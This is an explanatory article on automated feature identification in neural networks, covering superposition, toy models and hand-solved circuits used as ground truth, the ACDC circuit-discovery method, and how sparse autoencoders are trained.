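# Automated feature identification in neural networks: methods, tests against ground truth, and cost

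## What a feature is and why people want to find them automatically

Automated feature identification is the attempt to use programs to find the meaningful quantities inside a trained neural network and describe them in words. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights until the network does well on its data. They do not write the procedure that the network ends up with, and they almost never know what it is. Anyone with the weights can inspect every number the network computes between input and output, but the numbers come without labels.

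Automated feature identification is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists what people hope to gain from the field: monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, editing their internal mechanisms, predicting how they will act in new situations, and extracting knowledge from them that people lack. How much of this is achievable depends on whether a program can find a network's features, whether researchers can tell that it has found the right ones, and whether the results justify the resources required.

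### Activations, neurons and directions

A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. It computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b a list of fixed offsets and σ the non-linear function. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the layer has two units, with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and offsets of zero. The sums are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, which go on to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

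Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token separately. They expand its list into a larger set of hidden units, apply the non-linear function, and convert the result into numbers to add to the residual stream.

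In a transformer, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and defines a neuron's activation as the single number it outputs after the non-linearity. The neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 adds three times its vector. In some models activations can also be negative, and a neuron at −3 adds three times its vector in the opposite direction. Some researchers therefore treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units, called neuron poles.

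A list of activations can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this activation space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, such as (0.8, 0, 0.6). To measure how strongly an activation such as (1, 5, 2) points in that direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives 0.8 + 0 + 1.2 = 2. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The best-known evidence that directions can carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

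In some parts of a network it makes sense to look at single numbers, and in others only at directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose we apply an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding and build the inverse transformation into the weights that follow. The model behaves exactly as before, yet every individual number in the embedding has changed, so no single number can have had a special status. The same is true of the residual stream, but not of the hidden units in an MLP layer, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

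### What counts as a feature

In the broadest usage, a feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Sharkey and colleagues count what a feature is among the field's most significant open questions, even though the leading methods are designed to find features. Researchers use the word for a human concept, a direction in activation space or a unit of computation, so a program for finding features can succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another.

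If features are human concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here", a program for finding them succeeds when people recognise what it found, which is easy to test by asking them. But this definition excludes anything people do not yet understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, which might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands at first. Sharkey and colleagues describe something similar that has already happened in a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and a search for "carrying" would have found nothing.

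Treating features as directions gives a cleaner mathematical description. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength xᵢ, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. A method then succeeds if it finds directions that can rebuild the network's activations, and a computer can score that without human judgment. However, too many sets of directions pass this test. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. Both pairs can rebuild the same activations equally well, so picking the right one requires a further criterion, and choosing that criterion means making an assumption about how networks work. A single direction may also be too small a unit. An early version of this view took every feature to be one-dimensional, and Sharkey and colleagues count that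 version as refuted.

The remaining option is to define a feature by its role in the network's own processing. Elhage and colleagues lean this way. They prefer to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede this is slightly circular. Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, ask what drives a neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. On this view, a program succeeds when its account of a unit predicts how switching the unit off changes the model's behaviour.

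These standards can give very different results for the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An earlier automatic description, written from the inputs alone, did not mention John.

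### Why the field left single neurons

The simplest plan would be to treat each neuron as a feature. Early work on image networks gave this some support, since some neurons responded cleanly to a recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many others did not. The most famous of these, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, was active for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label can depend on what the observer counts as one concept.

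The leading explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could place three feature directions in it, at 120 degrees to one another. It could then measure each feature by how far the activation extends in that feature's direction, with a ReLU to set negative results to zero. When one feature is active at strength 1, the raw measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after the ReLU the reading is exact. When two are active at that strength, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. This overlap therefore causes little error if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, but a great deal if they are not.

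A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent a very large number of features while keeping the errors from overlap small. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but wrote that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

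Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Neurons would also appear to respond to several features if there were no more features than dimensions but the features' directions didn't line up with the neurons. That problem would be easier, because a change of coordinates would separate the features. Under superposition no such change exists, and older statistical tools such as principal component analysis also fail because they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. This reasoning led researchers to learned dictionaries. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set, each with its own direction. By January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues called learned dictionaries the most popular family of methods of their type. According to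 Shone and Dunlap, researchers also turned to them because representations appeared to change from layer to layer and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

Since October 2026, researchers have disputed the reason for moving from neurons to dictionaries. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Doubts about the move predate the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first posted in January, Arora, Wu and colleagues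 (2026) reported that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

### Finding, describing and checking

Whichever units one prefers, the task has the same three steps, which Sharkey and colleagues call decomposition, description and validation. A person or program first divides the network into candidate units. The next step is to describe what each unit means, usually in a short text about what activates it or what it does to the output. The last is to check whether the division and the descriptions are right.

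People who already know which concept they are looking for can take a shortcut. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use the network's activations to tell examples with the concept from examples without it. Sharkey and colleagues treat probing as a separate approach because it starts from a known concept and then tries to locate it in the network. Probing cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for, such as the Fourier method for clock arithmetic.

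Descriptions of neurons need to be checked separately because a fluent description can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets out two tests. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the concept it supposedly represents, and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. The paper applied these tests to descriptions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates.

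A researcher cannot tell from a failed test alone which earlier step went wrong. The description may be poor, or the unit may have been a bad choice because it combines parts of several features and no short description could fit it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore describe the process as a cycle, in which the researcher responds to a failure by revising either the division of the network or the hypothesis.

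### Why a program has to do it

People can do all of this by hand, and have done it very well for a handful of neurons, which some papers describe in extreme detail. The difficulty is the number of units. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and that frontier models have millions. At ten minutes a neuron, which is quick, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 26 years for GPT-2 XL alone. Learned dictionaries increase the number further because they are meant to offer more units than the network has dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million units, which would take more than 1,300 years at the same pace.

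A random sample of units would be enough to estimate how readable a network is on average, but not for most safety uses, which depend on finding the rare unit that nobody expected. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that even if researchers make sense of some of what each neuron does, a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, and that a neuron that looks harmless by itself could contribute to something harmful in combination with another. This is a reason to cover every unit and the connections between them, though even a full list of descriptions may not be enough.

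In 2023, OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* made an early attempt at full coverage, publishing GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The average score of the descriptions rose with the capability of the model that wrote them, which suggested that the method would improve as models did, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. Automation made it possible to describe every neuron, but the quality of the descriptions remained a problem. People cannot check that many by hand, and no one has a list of GPT-2 XL's true features to compare them with.

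## Small networks solved by hand as ground truth

A program for finding features returns an answer whether or not the answer is correct. A dictionary will contain directions even if the network does not use them, and a language model will write a description for any unit it is given. Without a list of correct answers, researchers often judge a result by whether it looks convincing. Sharkey and colleagues cite several "interpretability illusions", persuasive accounts of a model that later turned out to be false. Researchers can test the program by running it on a network whose features or mechanism they already know and comparing its output with the known answer.

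People may know the answer because they built it in or worked it out afterwards. Tests with more certain answers are usually less realistic. The answer is beyond doubt for artificial data, but for a part of a real language model it is only a careful researcher's best account.

### Artificial data and the toy model of superposition

Ground truth is most certain when the test uses artificial activations instead of a network. A researcher chooses some directions, gives each a random strength that is usually zero, and adds them up to make an activation. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) with strengths 2, 0 and 1 give the activation (2.6, 0.8). A method that receives thousands of such sums should return the three directions, and the researcher can measure how close its answers are. This shows whether the method works if activations are sparse sums of directions, but it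 provides no evidence that real activations have this form.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues goes one step further and lets a network choose the directions. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the input:

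h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h extends in each of these directions, and b is a list of offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on features the researcher has marked as important. Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing only the m most important features, but with the ReLU and sparse features, it stores more than m in superposition.

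Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. When the features are equally important and each is active on 5% of inputs, the trained network arranges them as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If every column of W has length 1, neighbouring features overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. An offset of −0.309 for every feature cancels the overlap between neighbours. The network then gives these read-outs when the active features have strength 1:

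| Active features | Read-out of 1 | Read-out of 2 | Read-out of 3 | Read-out of 4 | Read-out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours' outputs are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to zero. The network identifies the right feature, but its output is too low. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each reduces the other's output by 0.809, which gives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, and the ReLU sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 even though it is inactive.

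Training corrects the understated strength by lengthening the columns of W. With a length of about 1.2 and an offset of about −0.447, the output for a single active feature is exactly 1, although features 1 and 3 still cancel each other when both are active. This error adds little to the average loss because it is rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active on only about 2.3% of inputs.

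A method under test has to recover the five columns of W, which are the correct answer, from activations with only two numbers each. A later section reports how well sparse autoencoders do on problems of this kind. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tries to split the weights of the same toy model into parts, and the correct parts are again the columns of W. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses toy models to study the unwanted connections that superposition creates between features.

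Even with a small network, the researcher has to check what it learned. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the toy model to store 32 features of declining importance in eight dimensions. The model represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten entirely. A method that returned only those 22 would be correct, but a naive comparison with all 32 features in the input data would count ten failures.

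A known answer can also expose errors in the experiment itself that could go unnoticed on a real model. Another of Bal's tests had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and the network did not need superposition. Yet at the highest sparsity, about 82% of the features were classed as superposed in the first run. The cause was too little training, since very sparse features seldom appear in the training data. With 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension.

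### Transformers with a built-in algorithm

The toy model only has to copy its input, so it cannot show whether a method can find a procedure with several steps. Testing that requires a transformer that carries out a known procedure. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, takes a short program and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two such transformers. One outputs, at each position in a list, the fraction of items so far that are the letter x, so "a, x, b, x" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The other reverses a list. The correct answer for each is a circuit, a set of connected units that together carry out the task. The first circuit has 10 connections and the second has 15.

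Compiled weights differ from trained ones because the compiler stores each program variable separately, without the overlap that makes trained networks hard to read. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of transformers whose weights come from training that pushed each model to follow a chosen program.

Suppose the program is (a + b) × c, and the designer has assigned the sum a + b to one part of the network. The output should be 50 for a = 2, b = 3, c = 10, and 8 for a = 4, b = 4, c = 1. The training procedure runs both inputs and copies the activation of the assigned part from the second run into the first. If that part holds the sum, the first run should now output 8 × 10 = 80, which differs from both original answers. Training rewards the network for producing 80 and penalises it if parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting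 weights are more natural than compiled ones, but we can be sure that the network implements the intended circuit only to the extent that training succeeded.

### Networks that people worked out afterwards

In the remaining cases, nobody designed the mechanism. The most thoroughly solved example is a small transformer that learned a Fourier method for modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps and found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This matches the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12.

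The network never handles the angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each, and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network computes a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how far round the circle each step goes. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. The network does this for several values of w at once, which makes the correct answer stand out from those close to it.

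This explanation covers everything the network does on its training task. Conmy and colleagues note that nothing similar is currently feasible for language models, so researchers study those models one task at a time. But even complete analyses of tiny networks can be disputed. Modular addition is one of a family of problems called group operations, and Sharkey and colleagues cite three papers that interpreted networks trained on such problems differently.

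The curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 are the best-studied neurons in a network that does a practical task. One layer contains ten of them, each tuned to curves at a particular orientation. Researchers generated the images that activated these neurons most and tested the neurons on artificial curves of varied orientation and radius. They also rotated photographs and saw one neuron's activity fall as the next one's rose. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing a neuron's activations. The team then replaced the neurons with hand-built versions. Sharkey and colleagues cite this replacement as an example of how to validate an explanation.

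When the neuron the researchers studied most closely was strongly active, the image almost always contained a suitable curve, but weak activations were far more common and harder to classify. By a conservative estimate, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and to curves too faint for a person to notice. The study took months, although they had expected it to take a week.

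The standard example in a language model is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary met for lunch, and Mary handed a menu to", the model should continue with "John". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name. Backup name movers take over if the main ones fail, and negative name movers make the correct answer less likely.

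The circuit explains most, but not all, of the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues subtracted the score the model gives the wrong name from the score it gives the right one. The difference was 4.11 for the full model and 3.24 for the circuit alone.

### Grading an automatic method: ACDC

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used circuits like these to test ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC automates the slowest part of the manual work, finding which connections matter, but does not describe what those connections do.

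ACDC treats the network as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and the edges are the connections between them. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. The user supplies prompts that call for the task, along with corrupted prompts that do not. For IOI, a corrupted prompt uses three different names, so that no name repeats. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

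1. It takes one edge and replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model, using a standard measure called KL divergence.
3. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge.
4. It moves on to the next edge, until it has tested them all.

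The surviving edges are the proposed circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller one.

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC's result by treating the manual circuit as the correct answer, then counting how many of its edges ACDC kept and how many other edges it kept by mistake. They repeated this over many thresholds and summarised the trade-off as the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing.

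The best-known result comes from a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small receives "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a two-digit number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found the circuit by hand. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and those edges covered all five types of component identified by hand. But the manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Conmy and colleagues also had to use judgment in the encoding. They included only part of one group of connections, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit.

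The scores depended heavily on how ACDC was set up. An alternative to using values from a corrupted prompt is to replace them with zero, and this had opposite effects on real and compiled networks:

| Circuit | Score with values from corrupted prompts | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 0.982 | 0.906 |
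| Compiled: fraction of x | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled: list reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 |

ACDC's score also depended on the measure used to judge edges. On the Greater-Than task, it fell from 0.853 with KL divergence to 0.461 with the task's own measure of success. The well-known 68-edge circuit came from a run with that measure, at one well-chosen threshold. On the three language tasks, ACDC beat two older pruning methods when run with KL divergence and corrupted prompts. The older methods scored 0.823 and 0.789 on IOI.

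Some differences between ACDC's circuits and the manual ones are probably due to errors in the manual ones. In the Docstring task, ACDC included a head that the original researchers had left out at first and later added. It omitted two heads they had included, which turned out not to matter for these prompts. On IOI, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold far enough to find them, ACDC also returned heads that the manual study did not mention. The score counts these heads as mistakes, but they could equally be parts of the circuit that the manual study missed. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth probably includes unnecessary edges and lacks important ones.

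As a control that avoids this problem, they scrambled a network's weights so that it no longer had a circuit to find, then ran the methods again. When the two older methods replaced values with zeros, they could still produce subgraphs that appeared to improve on the task, which suggests they may be prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

ACDC is now mainly of historical interest. Later in 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that it was outperformed by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many replacements at once. Benchmarks have also changed. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, covers four tasks and five models. It scores circuits in real models mainly by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes, so it needs no manually identified circuit for comparison.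 Another track tests methods for locating a chosen variable inside an activation, which is closer to finding features. In that track, SAE latents did no better than plain neurons, and a supervised method did best.

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses, so hand-found circuits are still useful for checking whether an algorithm has found the right components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a test that runs six circuit-finding algorithms on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small and compares their top-scoring attention heads with the types of head already found by hand.

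### What experiments can establish about a circuit

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the evidence needed to settle a claim about a manual circuit when the circuit is uncertain. The bound depends on D*, the average information each intervention provides to distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If α is the acceptable probability of asserting a false claim, the experiment needs on average at least log(1/α)/D* interventions. With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, for example, that is about 300. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough, as when someone studies only the outputs of two networks that behave identically but compute differently.

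The theory was tested on networks small enough to calculate every answer exactly, then applied to indirect object identification (IOI). The IOI experiment runs two prompts with different correct answers and copies the last-token outputs of a few attention heads from one run to the other. If the model switches to the other prompt's answer, those heads carried the answer. The circuit's size is the smallest number of heads that produces this switch more than 90% of the time. This number is much smaller than the 26 heads in the manual circuit because it excludes the heads that perform earlier steps of the computation.

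GPT-2 Small needed three heads for the task, while five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random training seed, needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. The number of units needed also varied among 30 small recurrent networks that all solved their task perfectly. Ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Researchers therefore cannot use a circuit found by hand in one network as ground truth for another just because the two behave alike.

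He and colleagues also found that the usual way to test a circuit, running it on a batch of prompts and reporting the observed success rate, is less reliable than it looks. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Close calls take a long time to settle properly, because halving the distance between the true success rate and the threshold makes the experiment about four times as long.

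In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues statistically certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. It was harder to show that no smaller set was enough, because this required ruling out every alternative. For pairs of heads, that took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

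These certificates cover only part of what a manual analysis claims. They can establish that three heads are enough to produce the answer, but not that a particular head works by copying names. For a program that finds and describes features, claims about how a head works matter at least as much.

### How far results on easy cases carry over

The toy model's answers are certain, but its features are independent of one another, unlike real ones. For example, a text that mentions a goalkeeper is more likely than most to mention a penalty. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their model. The geometry is also fragile. When they made one of the five features in the pentagon much rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposing pairs. They expected real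 networks to contain this kind of uneven superposition, but they had no full theory of it.

Another danger is that researchers, with only a handful of well-understood circuits to test on, will keep adjusting a method until it recovers them. The ACDC results show that there is room for such tuning, since the best setting for the compiled networks was not the best for the real ones. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models could reward methods that fail to generalise to the settings that matter for safety. They compare the field's test networks to the fruit flies used in biology, and would like networks that need little compute, are open and representative, and come in several copies with different random seeds. The networks used so far, including GPT-2 and the modular addition transformer, meet only some of these criteria.

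The usual defence of such tests is that failure on an easy case is informative even if success is not. A sparse autoencoder relies on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and artificial data can satisfy this assumption perfectly, with no noise and no disputed answers. If the method still returns the wrong directions, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where the assumption may not hold. Bal similarly treats the toy results as calibration for the easy case, not as an estimate of performance on a production model.

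This argument is sound only if the test case is easier in every way that matters to the method. ACDC's score of 0.200 on list reversal would have been a reason to abandon it, but it scored 0.869 on IOI with the same kind of replacement. The compiled network was simpler but also unusual, because some of its components depend only on an item's position in the list. These components have the same value for the normal and corrupted prompts, so swapping one value for the other has no effect and ACDC deletes them. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information to recover such components at all, and the score was still poor until they used zeros as the replacement values. They could trace the failure to the replacement values because they knew which 15 edges ACDC should have found.

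## Sparse autoencoders: how a dictionary of features is learned

ACDC works with a network's existing units and finds which connections between them matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the network's activations from new units called latents. Each latent has a direction, and the full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. A latent is only a candidate feature until someone confirms that the network uses it.

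A more direct approach would be to train language models whose neurons each respond to one kind of thing. Anthropic tried this before turning to SAEs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which very few neurons, or even only one, could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens,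 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives better predictions. The effect comes from cross-entropy, the loss function used to train language models. SAEs use squared error instead, which does not reward mixing in the same way.

### The training procedure

An SAE usually learns from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Training repeats six steps:

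1. Run the language model on text and record the activation x for each token.
2. Encode x by computing a strength for every latent.
3. Set most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few latents stay active.
4. Decode by multiplying each active latent's direction by its strength and adding the results.
5. Compare the sum with x.
6. Adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the loss, and move on to the next batch of activations.

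The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. In the original design, the encoder, decoder and loss are:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z is the list of strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The offset b_pre is a fixed starting point, so the latents only need to represent how x differs from it.

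The first term of the loss, the squared error, trains the SAE to keep the information in x. With this term alone, the SAE could copy x perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for positive values and another for negative values, which would reveal nothing new. The second term, the L1 norm, is the sum of the strengths. It favors directions that can describe x with a small sum, and a larger λ allows more error in exchange for a smaller sum. If the loss had only this second term, the best solution would be to leave every latent off.

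The artificial data from the previous section shows how the L1 term can lead to the right answer. The true directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and strengths of 2, 0 and 1 gave the activation (2.6, 0.8). The first two directions alone can also rebuild this activation, with strengths of 2.6 and 0.8. Both solutions are exact and use two latents, but the L1 term is smaller for the true strengths, which add up to 3, than for the alternative strengths, which add up to 3.4.

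The SAE could reduce the L1 term without changing its reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Developers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1.

The encoder computes all the strengths in a single pass. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is much harder, and older dictionary-learning methods search for it step by step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but preferred the simpler encoder because it can handle billions of activations and because a more powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should separate overlapping features about as well as the model does.

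### Deciding which latents stay active

The L1 penalty makes every strength too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is present with strength s, and one latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent's strength is z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's strength is 0.9 for a feature of strength 1, and 0 for any feature weaker than 0.1.

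Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI removed the L1 penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024). Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, strengths of 1.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1.4, 0.9, 0 and 0. The loss is just the squared error. Developers can also set L0, the average number of active latents, directly, whereas with L1 they have to try different values of λ until they get the L0 they want. At the same L0, TopK SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than the original design, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary.

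TopK allows every token the same number of latents, although some tokens presumably carry more information than others. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and an average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the 50,000 largest strengths, so one token may use 20 latents and another 90. During training, the latents that stay active for one token therefore depend partly on the other tokens in the batch. After training, users remove this dependence by replacing the batch limit with a fixed cut-off.

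JumpReLU SAEs, from Google DeepMind, learn a separate cut-off for each latent. A strength above the cut-off passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

An active latent adds the same amount to this penalty whether its strength is 1 or 10, so the penalty doesn't shrink it. The cut-offs are hard to train because a small change to one usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so the ordinary gradient is zero and can't be used to adjust the cut-off. Developers instead use an approximate gradient based on strengths close to the cut-off.

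In *Gemma Scope 2*, the report on a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU with two changes. They penalised departures from a target L0 and added a penalty on latents that are active too often. With a strong version of the second penalty, no latent was active more than 10% of the time.

Even with a low squared error, an SAE may lose a small part of an activation that strongly affects the language model's output. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained some of their SAEs a little further. They put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and added a loss term for how much the language model's predictions changed.

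### Feature absorption

Sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary even when every feature is a single direction and the SAE has one latent for each. Suppose features a and b have perpendicular directions of length 1, and b is present only when a is. For example, a could be "starts with S" and b the word "short". The model's activation is then either a or a + b.

The true dictionary has the directions a and b. Its rival has a and the merged direction (a + b)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. Both rebuild both activations exactly, but at different costs:

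| Activation | L1 with a and b | L1 with a and (a + b)/√2 | Active latents with a and b | Active latents with a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1.414 | 2 | 1 |

The squared error is zero for both dictionaries, so the penalty decides between them, and it is lower for the wrong one.

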